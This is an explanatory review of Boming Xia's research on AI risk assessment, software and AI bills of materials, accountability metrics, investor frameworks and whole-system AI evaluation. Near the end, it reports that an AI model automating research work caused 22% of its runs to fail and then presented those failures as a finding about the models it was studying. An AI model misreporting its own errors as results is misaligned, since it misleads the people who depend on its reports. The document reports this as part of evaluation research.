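# Boming Xia's work on AI safety evaluation, guardrails and responsible AI governance

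## Boming Xia's career and first studies of AI risk assessment and software supply chains (2022 to mid-2023)

Boming Xia is a software engineering researcher in Australia who studies how organisations can assess, document and control the risks of the AI systems they build or buy. He is a postdoctoral research fellow at the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide. The University of Adelaide's machine learning institute and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, launched the centre in December 2024, according to Lot Fourteen (2024), the innovation precinct that houses it. His 2023 papers list his earlier affiliations with Data61 (CSIRO's digital and AI research arm) and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney.

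Xia nearly always publishes with the same senior colleagues: Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and Zhenchang Xing. According to their CSIRO staff pages, Lu heads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group and sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Zhu is a CSIRO research director, a former head of Data61 and a conjoint professor at UNSW. Xing leads Data61's team on software engineering for AI. Lu and Xia had already worked together on *IoT-CCAC* (Bouras, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a blockchain-based way to control access to networked devices.

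Xia led the survey of risk frameworks, the interview study and the blockchain design described below, and later a catalogue of accountability metrics and several papers on evaluation and agents. His University of Adelaide staff profile, *Mr Boming Xia*, lists Scopus citation counts. Tingting Bi led the most cited paper, a study of GitHub discussions (30 citations), and Dawen Zhang led the second, on privacy and copyright (28). The metrics catalogue has 27 citations, the blockchain design 16 and an evaluation framework 11. The profile omits the framework survey and the interview study, so these figures understate his total.

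Some terms recur throughout this work. Responsible AI means developing and using AI in ways that benefit people, society and the environment and keep the risk of harm low. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the whole product, including one or more models, ordinary software, tools and safeguards. Xia's later work on evaluation starts from this distinction. An agent is an AI system built on a large general-purpose model that plans and acts towards a goal, often by using tools. A guardrail is a mechanism inside or around a model that keeps the model or system within set limits. A multivocal literature review systematically reviews both academic papers and practitioner sources, such as company documents and government frameworks.

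### A survey of sixteen risk frameworks

By 2022 governments and companies had begun to supplement their ethical principles for AI with questionnaires, templates and scoring tools for checking projects for risk. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a mapping study of these methods, which means it sorts them into categories and looks for gaps.

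In November 2022 the team searched five academic sources, and used Google to find industrial documents. The search string combined words for AI or machine learning with "impact" or "risk" and with verbs such as assess, measure, mitigate and manage. One author scored the results for concreteness at 0, 0.5 or 1, and two others reviewed the scores. The team then excluded every academic paper because it wanted frameworks in current use, and the papers either discussed industrial frameworks already in the set or gave too little detail on how to carry out an assessment.

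Sixteen frameworks remained. Government agencies had issued nine of them, and ten were published or last updated in 2022. The paper's table lists five from the United States. The mixed set includes a draft of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, a spreadsheet from the state of Pennsylvania, Microsoft's impact assessment template and a World Economic Forum toolkit for products that children use.

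To compare documents that use different terms, the authors translated each into Australia's eight AI ethics principles: fairness, accountability, contestability, human-centred values, privacy and security, safety and reliability, transparency and explainability, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment. Eleven of the sixteen frameworks state their principles. All eleven cover wellbeing and human-centred values, ten cover fairness and nine cover privacy. Only five cover contestability, the principle that people can challenge an AI decision that affects them and seek redress.

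The five frameworks that organise their questions by principle are the same five: those of NIST, the European Commission's expert group, the World Economic Forum, Microsoft and the German organisation AlgorithmWatch. With so few documents, the overlap may be chance, though a checklist that goes through the principles one at a time does make it harder to forget one. The authors acknowledge that the frameworks that state no principles may still cover some of them implicitly.

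Thirteen of the sixteen frameworks set out a procedure, all using a questionnaire. The European and Canadian tools calculate a result from the answers, while most of the others rely on a person to judge them. Xia and colleagues considered this a weakness because the outcome depends on the assessor's beliefs and experience, and they called for objective tools to supplement the questions. They also found that only three frameworks consider the people who buy AI systems. Five frameworks give specific advice on reducing the risks that an assessment uncovers, seven mention the subject briefly, and four omit it.

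Xia and co-authors adapted their scheme for describing risks from the emergency management plan of Colac Otway, a shire in the Australian state of Victoria. In this scheme, a hazard is a source of harm outside the AI system. Exposure covers the people, property and other systems that the hazard could reach. A vulnerability is a weakness inside the system that makes it susceptible to the hazard. Mitigation risk is any danger that a remedy introduces or leaves behind.

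Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. Fraudsters with forged payslips are a hazard, and the bank's money is exposed to them. The model is vulnerable if it relies too heavily on one payslip format. If the bank responds by sending every payslip in that format to a human reviewer, honest applicants may wait for weeks, which is a mitigation risk. All sixteen frameworks cover vulnerability in some way, and fifteen cover hazard and exposure. Only two, one from New South Wales and one from the Netherlands, include mitigation risk, and only as a brief mention.

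The paper argues for frameworks that are "concrete" and "connected", the two words used in its title. Whether a framework is concrete depends on who is using it. A manager may find the question "have you addressed bias?" concrete enough, while a developer can do nothing with it. The paper criticizes the "trivialized" concreteness of many frameworks, which, for example, list the sources of bias without offering remedies or refer the reader to older risk methods that predate AI. A connected framework ties each high-level demand to a technique that somebody at a lower level can carry out, and it arranges its questions so that one answer determines which question comes next. Only the European tool arranged its questions this way to any extent. Half of the frameworks described the steps of an assessment at least partly, but only a Dutch one named the people responsible at each step, and none listed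 the data, tools or money needed for each step.

Two researchers extracted the data independently and resolved their differences by discussion, so the counts of what the documents contain are fairly reliable. The selection of documents is less reliable because it depended on a judgement about concreteness that the team calls subjective. The team also did not observe anyone using a framework. It is plausible that a missing question leads an organisation to miss a risk, but this is an inference from the text of the documents. The team next built its own bank of risk questions.

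### What a software bill of materials records, and why firms hold it back

Xia's other early line of research concerned the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. The minimum list that the US government recommended in 2021 has seven fields: the component's supplier, name, version and unique identifier, its dependency relationships, the author of the record and a timestamp. A company that hears of a flaw in a library can use an SBOM to check whether its products include that library. The need for SBOMs became more urgent after attackers hid malicious code in an update of SolarWinds' Orion software, which many US agencies used. In May 2021 a presidential order required companies that sell software to the US government to supply SBOMs.

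It was unclear how far practice had followed. Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, interviewed 17 practitioners from 13 organisations in seven countries. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and sorted the codes separately, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The team drew 26 statements from the results and put them to a wider group in an online survey. Of the 129 responses, 65 were complete and came from people in 15 countries who were familiar with SBOMs.

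About 91% of respondents agreed that transparency was the biggest benefit of SBOMs, and 86% thought the benefits outweighed the costs. Yet 83% agreed that the third-party components they used came without an SBOM, and 54% agreed that producers do not always generate a new one when the software changes. The results of an earlier Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations were much more encouraging, with 90% reporting that they had started or were planning work on SBOMs. Both results can be true, since a company can have started and still cover only a few of its products.

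Firms hesitate to share an SBOM because it may reveal trade secrets, and 63% of respondents agreed that attackers could exploit the information in it. Some interviewees thought this fear was exaggerated, because capable attackers already have tools for working out what a program contains, so an open SBOM mainly helps defenders. Still, 77% of respondents wanted access control for the SBOMs of proprietary software, and 60% wanted suppliers to be able to share only part of an SBOM.

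Buyers worry about whether an SBOM is accurate. One interviewee described how a release engineer might alter an SBOM at the last minute because the customer would otherwise reject the product. About 69% of respondents agreed that end users cannot validate the SBOMs that existing tools generate.

The 65 participants were a small, self-selected sample, recruited through the authors' contacts, social media and emails to more than 2,000 GitHub developers. The interviewees had worked with SBOMs for only 1.4 years on average. The sample probably over-represents enthusiasts, which makes the low adoption they reported more credible. A later independent study, *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders (2023)*, surveyed five groups of stakeholders, and only 84 of the 150 responses indicated any familiarity with SBOMs.

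In *On the Way to SBOMs*, Bi, Xia and colleagues (2023) studied the problems that developers report while they work. Bi led the study and Xia was second author. The team read 4,786 discussions from 510 GitHub projects by hand and assigned 41% to planning an SBOM, 31% to constructing it, 18% to delivering it and 10% to maintaining it. Many of the problems were mundane. In one project, generating SBOMs for three software images added half an hour to every build, which then failed because the machine ran out of disk space.

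About 65% of the issues were still unresolved. The paper gives the average time to a fix as roughly 25 days in one place and 20.3 in another, but both figures understate the delay because they leave out issues that were still open. Around three-quarters of the discussions about delivery were also open. At that stage a supplier has to get the list to a customer securely, a problem Xia took up next.

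### Proving one fact without showing the list

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Software Supply Chains*, designed a system that lets a supplier vouch for a software bill of materials (SBOM) and choose how much of it to disclose. The system is built on verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that anyone can check with the signer's public key.

An oversight authority, such as a government agency or certification body, first vets a software supplier and issues it an eligibility credential. The supplier then produces an SBOM for its product and stores it on its own servers. A second credential goes onto the blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can quietly rewrite. It contains a description of the SBOM, a link to it or a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of it, and a reference to the eligibility credential. A buyer verifies the signatures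 on both credentials and checks the ledger to see whether either has been revoked. If a supplier falsifies an SBOM, the authority can penalize it or withdraw its eligibility. Components carry credentials too, and each buyer has to check only its direct supplier, so trust passes along the chain.

The authors distinguish three degrees of disclosure. A supplier that is willing to show everything needs only the signature, which proves that nobody has altered the list. One that wants to show selected entries can use a Merkle tree. It computes a hash of every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. To reveal one entry, the supplier hands over that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The buyer recomputes the root and compares it with the value in the credential. For n entries this takes about log₂ n hashes, so one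 entry out of 1,024 needs ten, and the other 1,023 stay hidden. (Component names are easy to guess, so a careful implementation mixes a random value into each entry before hashing it.)

A supplier can also answer a single question about its SBOM without showing any entries. Suppose version 2 of "component A" turns out to have a critical flaw, and the supplier uses version 1. The supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove to the buyer that the SBOM behind the published hash does not contain version 2.

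The team built a small prototype and ran it on a simulated blockchain. It handled 37 to 40 transactions a second, and transactions took 13.7 seconds on average to confirm, mostly because the researchers had set a 12-second interval between blocks. The prototype used Merkle trees, and the paper reports no test of the zero-knowledge option. To assess security, the researchers explained how the design addresses each item on a standard list of ten web application risks, but nobody tested it with attacks. No supplier or buyer tried the system. The researchers acknowledge that a controlled setting may hide problems of scale and that the reliance on blockchain may put users off.

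Even if the system ran perfectly, it could not show that an SBOM was correct in the first place. *Supply Chain Insecurity (2024)* identifies the same limit in two existing signing tools, in-toto and Cosign, which can show that an SBOM is unaltered but not that it was correct to begin with. A proof that component A version 2 is absent from the list does not rule out a copy that the supplier forgot to list or left out on purpose. The design relies on the authority's vetting and the threat of penalties to address this, and both depend on somebody discovering the error.

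### From software to AI: the AIBOM

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the inventory to components specific to AI systems. In the interview study, Xia and colleagues proposed that it record data, models, code and configuration, accompanied by registries showing which versions belong together. They suggested keeping these registries outside the AIBOM because they change far more often than the component list. Practitioners were less sure that AI needs separate treatment, with 48% agreeing that SBOMs for AI software differ from ordinary ones and 25% disagreeing.

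The blockchain paper added restrictions on use, such as a ban on military applications, as well as known risks and quality problems. Its abstract claims to coin the term AIBOM, although the interview study had used it some months earlier. Iain Barclay and colleagues had already proposed a related idea, bills of materials for data, in 2019.

For example, a company might sell hospitals an assistant for drafting discharge letters. It might license version 1 of a language model from another firm, adapt it with 50,000 of its own old letters and build ordinary software around it. An SBOM would list the web server and the database library with their versions. It might also include the model, but only as another component. The AIBOM would list the model's supplier and version, its training data, the 50,000 letters and the tests the company ran. It would also state that the model is meant for drafting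 letters, not diagnosis, and that it sometimes omits dosages.

Now the model's supplier announces that someone tampered with the training data of version 2. The hospital wants to know whether its assistant is affected, and the company can prove that version 2 is not in its inventory without revealing the rest of the inventory. When the company later moves to version 3, it issues a new AIBOM, and the old one stays on the ledger. Xia and colleagues call a sequence of AIBOMs like this a "chain of AIBOM" and expect it to help decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

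The example also shows a weakness, which is that the company knows only what the supplier chooses to disclose about the model's training data. If an upstream supplier provides no credential, the design lets the company ask for one, issue its own after security checks, or leave the entry without one. A buyer of a closed commercial model can hardly check its training data, so it may have to leave that entry without a credential.

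In 2023 the two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were already adding fields for machine learning, but in October 2025 *TAIBOM (2025)*, a proposal for trustworthy AIBOMs, still described the idea as emerging. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (2026), which was produced by a working group led by Italy and Germany. It covers models, datasets, software components, providers and licences, according to CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). TechInformed reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA advises organisations to use it alongside the general SBOM requirements, since an AI system is still software.

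The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 agencies say the inventory is not enough by itself and want organisations to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. France's agency, ANSSI, expects revisions as the technology changes, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

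The rules for ordinary software have advanced further. In July 2026, CISA and partners including Australia's cyber security centre issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced the US list from 2021. Trent (2026) explains in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs a legal requirement when it applies in full from 11 December 2027.

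## Turning principles into checks for companies and investors (2023 to 2024)

A hospital can learn from an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) which parts went into the assistant it bought, but not who is responsible for a letter that leaves out a dosage. In 2023 and 2024, Xia and his colleagues turned broad principles of accountability, and of responsible AI more widely, into criteria that an outsider could check. They produced a catalogue of accountability metrics, a bank of risk questions and a scoring framework for investors. Xia led the catalogue, and Sung Une Lee of Data61 led the other two, with Xia as a co-author.

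### Eleven checks for accountability

It can be hard to tell who is responsible for an AI system when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells access to it through the cloud, because each can blame the others. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared existing collections of AI metrics. It found that the NIST and OECD collections concentrated on properties of models, such as accuracy and bias, and had nothing on accountability. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, covered accountability for whole systems, but not for generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

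The team built its catalogue from a multivocal literature review. In September 2023 it searched five academic databases for titles that combined a term for AI with "accountability" or "accountable", and went through the proceedings of a leading conference on the subject. It kept 40 academic studies after screening. A Google search and a review of six well-known governance frameworks produced seven practitioner sources, and following up references brought the total to 24. One author sorted the practices in these 64 sources into themes, and three others reviewed the result. The title search would have missed a good paper on auditing if its title contained neither "accountability" nor "accountable".

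The catalogue divides accountability into three parts. Responsibility establishes who answers to whom, auditability means there is evidence of what those people did, and redressability covers ways to put things right after harm, including compensation. Across the three parts there are 11 process metrics, each of which checks whether an organisation carries out a given procedure. The term "metric" is used loosely, since the answer is usually yes or no.

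The team attaches two other kinds of metric to the procedures, following a scheme from conventional software measurement. Resource metrics are the laws, guidelines and tools that help an organisation carry out a procedure. Product metrics are the documents and system features that result from it. The team looked for both only where it had already found a matching procedure, and it admits that they were often just implied in the literature.

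| Part of accountability | Process metrics | Examples of resources | Examples of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Roles and responsibilities; governance committee; organisational risk tolerance; training; capability assessment | Risk management guidelines, legislation | Contracts, job descriptions, policy documents, training certificates |
| Auditability | Data provenance; model provenance; system provenance and logging; auditing | Audit guidelines, documentation templates, blockchain tools | Provenance records, automatic logs, audit reports |
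| Redressability | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy | Incident management tools, design case studies | Incident records, user reporting features, backup components |

Data provenance, meaning where data came from and what happened to it, shows how process, resources and products fit together. The company in the earlier example adapted a language model with 50,000 of its old discharge letters. The process metric is whether the company records where the letters came from, how it collected and cleaned them, and how each version of the dataset differs from the last. The company should also check that the letters are accurate and representative and that using them complies with privacy law. Its resources might include an AIBOM or a datasheet, which is a standard template for describing a dataset. The products are the completed datasheet and a system feature that logs every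 change. An auditor who wants to know whether the letters include children's records can then start from the datasheet instead of relying on an engineer's memory.

An auditor learns from a "yes" only that a record exists, and the datasheet could still be wrong or half empty. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that binary answers may miss much of the complexity of AI systems. They had not yet validated the metrics, though user testing was under way.

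The metrics for redressability also cover less than its definition suggests. The two metrics concern incident reporting and redundancy, and the paper's example of redundancy is the pair of chips in Tesla's Autopilot. A spare chip may prevent an accident, but it doesn't help someone already hurt, and none of the 11 metrics checks whether an injured person receives compensation.

### A bank of 245 questions

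The team's question bank covers all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles, whereas the catalogue treats one in depth. Work on the bank had started earlier, as a sequel to the C2AIRA survey of risk frameworks. In *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) extracted 382 questions from five of the survey's sixteen frameworks, those of NIST, the European Commission's expert group, the Canadian government, New South Wales and Microsoft. They then merged overlapping questions, leaving 293.

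In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) cut the total again, to 245 questions in 26 risk categories, even though they added ten questions from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, after an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A version of the question bank paper appeared in the journal ACM Computing Surveys in 2026, according to Xia's University of Adelaide profile.

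The number of questions in the bank on human, social and environmental wellbeing fell from 71 to 14, while the number on accountability rose from 36 to 57, largely because of the new legal and management material. Both versions have four questions on contestability, people's right to challenge a decision. Xia's survey had found that few frameworks cover this right, and the bank has the same gap because it was assembled from those frameworks.

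Each question belongs to one of three levels, for executives, managers and developers. On transparency, the executive's question is whether all users can understand the system's output. The manager's is whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and the developer's is whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that could do the work. An assessor starts with the top question in a category and then either continues to the detailed ones or moves to the next category, so a low-risk project need not answer all 245 questions. The C2AIRA survey had called for questions linked in this way.

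In 2023 the researchers tested the question bank on eight projects at an Australian national research organisation, in fields such as health, food and energy. They chose three to five questions for each principle and held 90-minute interviews with the project leaders, often joined by other team members. Some months later they returned with more detailed questions. They rated each risk by its likelihood and impact on a three-by-three grid.

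Accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because projects had not documented who was responsible for what and could not trace their decisions. The questions prompted the leader of a drug discovery project to consider for the first time who owned chemical formulas stored in university repositories. Participants complained that the question bank was long and that some questions made little sense for a project that had barely begun, so the team assigned each question to a stage of development.

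The drug discovery case is decent evidence that the questions can reveal a risk that a capable person has missed. The trial is less informative about the three levels, because these projects had a flat hierarchy and the same people could answer everything from strategy to technical detail. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in commercial projects. The researchers who wrote the bank also ran the assessments, and they did not compare it with an older checklist.

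### A scoring framework for investors

Shareholders can influence companies in ways that researchers can't, and many already judge companies by environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) added responsible AI to that assessment. Two of the paper's eight authors worked at Alphinity, an Australian fund manager. Xia is the fourth author, but he is not listed on the project team in the accompanying report for investors, Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024).

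The team interviewed 28 listed companies in eight sectors. About 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI, and only 10% had published one. Interviewees consistently named data privacy and cybersecurity as the most important issues, and none identified human rights as a concern. Of the companies invited, 34% declined, citing limited experience with AI or worries about market sensitivity. The 28 are therefore probably better prepared than most, and the share with a policy may be lower among listed companies overall.

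Investors can use the framework to screen how a sector uses AI, then score a company's governance, and finally examine its practices in detail.

The screening step covers 27 uses of AI, three in each of nine sectors. For each use, the investor marks the effect on three environmental and six social topics as positive, negative, both or negligible. The impact level depends only on how many topics the use affects. It is High for eight or nine topics, Medium for four to seven, and Low for three or fewer.

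The uses that Lee and colleagues worked through include credit scoring, which they marked as negative for carbon emissions and labour management. They marked it as both positive and negative for diversity, human rights, customers and community, and data privacy, since a model with better data can extend credit to more people or repeat old biases against them. They marked resource efficiency and ecosystems as not applicable and left health and safety blank. That makes N = 6, so the impact level is Medium.

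The rule measures the breadth of an application's effects, not how dangerous they are. If all six marks were positive, N would still be 6 and the level would still be Medium, although a lending model that harmed nobody would be a very different investment. The uses in the information technology sector, which include automating business tasks, affect all nine topics and so rate High, above a credit model that could wrongly deny people loans.

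The framework counts benefits because investors care about opportunities as well as threats. The impact level is one of three inputs to the final "materiality" rating. The others are a risk class adapted from the EU AI Act and a judgement about whether the effects would stay within an industry or spread through the economy. The framework puts credit scoring in the economy-wide group. It adds the three scores with equal weights, and the investor can override the result. The severity of a harm can therefore affect the rating only through the risk class or the investor's own judgement.

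The governance step has ten indicators worth one point each, and a company needs eight points for a High rating. The indicators include a board with explicit responsibility for AI, a public policy, staff training and internal tracking of incidents. Equal weights make the score easy to calculate, but a company gets as much credit for having one director with a technology background as for having a working system to track incidents.

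For the detailed "deep dive" step, the team adapted 42 questions, mainly from the question bank. The investor scores each from 0 to 5 according to how much the company discloses, with 0 for no evidence and 5 for evidence that leaves nothing more to ask. An average of at least 4.5 is rated Strong, at least 3 Moderate, at least 1.5 Weak, and anything lower Unacceptable.

Suppose a company scores 5, 4, 2 and 0 on four questions about one principle. Its average is 2.75, which is Weak. A minimal statement on the fourth question would score 1 and raise the average to 3, which is Moderate. An investor cannot tell from the zero whether the company does nothing or has not published what it does. The scale gives companies a reason to disclose more, which is one of its purposes, but it could favour a company with good reporting over one with good practice.

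### The box-ticking objection

An organisation can pass a yes-or-no check just by having a document, regardless of its quality. In the question bank paper, Lee and colleagues call this danger a "checkbox mentality". They say assessors should require evidence for each answer, attach measures of quality, and use the answers to detailed questions as a crude check on the general ones. For example, an executive's "yes" on transparency would mean little if the developers had never considered a simpler model.

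The trial with eight projects did not test this reply. The developers of a prototype risk assessment chatbot, who wanted to build on the first version of the bank, pointed out to Lee and colleagues that it had no concrete risk metrics. The authors rely instead on the investor project, which paired detailed questions with suggested metrics and a scale for judging evidence. Investors in the workshops asked for clearer wording and instructions on how to evaluate answers, and the team supplied both.

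That is evidence that the questions became easier to use. Neither trial tested whether demanding evidence exposes weak procedures that a plain "yes" would hide. To test that, researchers would have to assess the same organisations with and without the demand. Some of the metrics are also hard to interpret. For example, a high number of AI incidents reported to outsiders could mean that a company is careless or that it is honest.

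Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet extended the evidence-based approach to the whole question bank. In the same paper, they propose a compliance score for the EU AI Act that returns to yes-or-no answers, with one point for each of 21 questions. Only a score of 21 counts as full compliance. A system without human oversight loses one point, the same as a system missing from the EU's register. Lee and colleagues exempt questions that do not apply but leave the target at 21, so a company that rightly skips one question can reach only "partial compliance" unless it adjusts the formula.

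### Use by investors since April 2024

CSIRO says it and Alphinity released the framework as an open-source toolkit in April 2024. Lee and colleagues write that more than 1,000 people downloaded the report in the first week, while about 100 downloaded the toolkit. People had to give personal details to get the toolkit, which may explain part of the difference, but some may also have wanted to read about the scoring method without applying it.

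The evidence that the framework has been used comes from Alphinity. Its *One Year On* describes 15 further engagements with companies in which insights from the framework guided the discussion. Its ESG report for 2024 lists responsible AI among the common topics in its meetings with about 120 companies. Its *Responsible Investment Report 2025* (2026) includes responsible AI among the ESG topics that the firm ranked by importance for that year. Alphinity co-developed the framework, so it has an obvious reason to use it, and a framework can guide a conversation without changing an investment decision. Use by an investor that did not help develop the framework would be stronger evidence.

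Alphinity (2025) presents the framework both as a standard for responsible AI and as something investors can adapt to their needs. These aims conflict to some extent, because investors who choose different questions, weights and thresholds can't compare their scores for the same company.

*OntoMetric* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on which Xia is the fifth of six authors, uses a language model to extract ESG metrics, with their units and calculation methods, from reporting standards. It does not assess companies or their use of AI. The system gives the model a schema of permitted entries and relationships, then discards any entry that fails either a second check by the model or a set of six fixed rules.

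The system extracted 364 entries from five reporting standards and kept 295. A plain prompt produced only six that passed the same checks, and Yu and colleagues calculate that their method cut the cost per valid entry 48-fold. Much of that advantage arises because the checks test whether entries fit a schema that the plain prompt did not contain. The same language model extracted the entries and judged their meaning, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge could hide systematic errors.

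### Privacy and copyright across the life of the data

In *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023) explain why a fix at any single stage would not fully protect an artist whose pictures were used to train a model. If the developer took the pictures from a sharing site without recording who made them, it may be unable to ask for her consent or credit her. Once training has spread her work across the model's weights, removing it may require retraining the model, because techniques for "unlearning" data had not proved effective on large models. A simple trick in the wording of a request can get past a filter on the output. Another developer may also train a new model on the first model's output and inherit the problem.

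Developers who took a lifecycle view would start keeping the records that later stages need when they collected the data. The paper calls for consent management that follows the data, and for unlearning methods that draw on training records and limit side effects such as lower accuracy. It also proposes guardrails at several stages and an AIBOM that includes consent and licences. These are research directions, and the paper includes no prototype or experiment.

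## Evaluating whole AI systems instead of models alone (2024 to 2026)

The question bank and the accountability metrics can show whether an organisation follows sensible procedures, but they give little direct evidence of how its AI system behaves. Learning that requires examining the system itself. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024), lead author Xia and co-authors including Zhu, Lu and Xing argue that most evaluations examine only the model.

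One of their examples is a self-parking car. Its developers may show that the model recognises objects accurately, but the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. Suppose the model correctly identifies a bollard behind the car, but the braking software reacts half a second late and the car hits it. Testing the model on photographs would not reveal this fault, because the test doesn't include the braking software.

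The paper is short and conceptual. It proposes common definitions, a taxonomy of evaluations and a map of who is involved at each stage, but reports no trial of any of them.

### A common vocabulary

People in machine learning, software engineering and AI governance use the same words differently. A machine learning researcher validates a model by scoring it on data reserved for that purpose, while a software engineer validates a product by checking whether it does what its users need. Hospital staff who read "validated" in a brochure could easily assume the second meaning when the vendor meant the first.

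Xia and Zhu use "evaluation" for any assessment of a model or system against set criteria, whether or not the assessment involves running it. Testing means running it on chosen cases and comparing its behaviour with what the testers expected. The company that sells the assistant for discharge letters could test it on 200 old sets of case notes. Testing includes red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Benchmarking compares performance on a common set of tasks. The company might benchmark two language models before choosing one.

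Verification checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, such as that every letter has a field for dosage. Validation checks whether the system suits its users' purposes. A letter with a dosage field may still be useless to a family doctor if it is nine pages long. Capability evaluation looks for everything a general-purpose model or system can do, including dangerous things and things its developers never planned. It might reveal that the assistant also proposes diagnoses when a doctor asks for them.

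Risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of harmful events, such as a missing dosage that leads to an overdose. Impact assessment covers wider and slower effects, including whether junior doctors stop learning to write such letters.

The paper also distinguishes accuracy from correctness. Accuracy is how faithfully a model or system completes its task, while correctness is whether the whole system does what its specification promises. For example, a translation model may accurately translate every sentence it receives, but the system is still incorrect if it drops the last page of each document.

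The authors' use of "benchmark" is not fully consistent. They define benchmarks as public datasets and metrics but later name the EU AI Act as a benchmark for general AI systems. The Act contains neither, so someone would have to turn its articles into measurable tasks before it could be used as one.

### Which evaluations each kind of system needs

The taxonomy divides AI into narrow AI, which does a specific task or set of tasks, and general AI, which can handle many tasks, including some its developers did not intend. It then treats the model and the system separately.

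| | Quality and risk | Accuracy or correctness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI model | Yes | Accuracy, by testing | No |
| General AI model | Yes, by benchmarking | Accuracy, by benchmarking and testing | Yes, by benchmarking and red teaming |
| Narrow AI system | Yes, including usability and maintainability | Accuracy and correctness, by testing | No |
| General AI system | Yes, by benchmarking | Accuracy and correctness, by benchmarking and testing | Yes, including the effects of tools, guardrails and users |

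Capability appears twice for general AI because a system can do things that its model cannot do alone. For example, a language model can draft a fraudulent email, and once a developer connects it to a mail server and a list of addresses, it can send ten thousand of them. A guardrail can instead block something the model would do alone.

The taxonomy also covers the parts of a system. Evaluators check data for quality, bias and privacy, and test ordinary software components in the usual way. Guardrails count as components too, and evaluators would assess them for generalisability, customisability, interpretability and alignment with standards.

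Two of the paper's choices are open to question. Its introduction names highly capable narrow AI as a safety concern, but its taxonomy does not require capability evaluation for narrow AI. A specialised protein-design model could have dangerous abilities its developers never planned, and evaluators would have to catch them when assessing quality and risk. The paper also excludes the integration of AI and non-AI components from its scope, although it calls this integration critical. The fault in the parking example is in the integration of the model with the brakes.

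### Who takes part

Xia and Zhu connect the evaluations to six roles and to the stages of an AI system's life, which they adapt from NIST's risk management framework. In the discharge letter example, the firm that trained the language model is the producer, and the company that sells the assistant is the provider. A partner supplies a related service, such as data, integration or auditing. The hospital is the deployer because it makes the assistant available to its staff. The doctors are users, and the patients are affected entities. One organisation can hold several roles.

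Xia and co-authors worry that producers tend to evaluate their products internally, without involving the deployer. The firm that trained the language model has never seen this hospital's case notes, and the hospital cannot inspect the model. If neither passes on what it knows, each may assume that the other has checked for missing dosages. An AI bill of materials could give the hospital the producer's test results, but the hospital would still need to test the assistant on its own notes.

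The paper does not combine model-level and system-level evaluation, or general and context-specific evaluation, into one procedure. It leaves that "integrated" framework to later work.

### Scores that change with the setting

Independent evidence from late 2026 supports the claim that a high score on general benchmarks does not guarantee good work in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

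Epoch scores each piece of work by the share of an employee's grading criteria that it satisfies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a low-quality piece of work in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. GPT-6 Astra could not have made this mistake on a benchmark that scores only final answers to fixed questions.

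Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in that round, a month earlier, although Fable 5.1 was behind on the index. The round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, so the averages are rough. The comparison supports testing AI in the setting where people will use it. It does not test Xia's taxonomy, since Epoch measured the quality of work instead of safety and did not examine whether the taxonomy helps evaluators find more faults.

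Xia had a small part in an international exercise on another aspect of context, the user's language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists him and Lu among 46 contributors. Singapore's AI safety institute led the work, with government bodies from seven other countries and the European Union.

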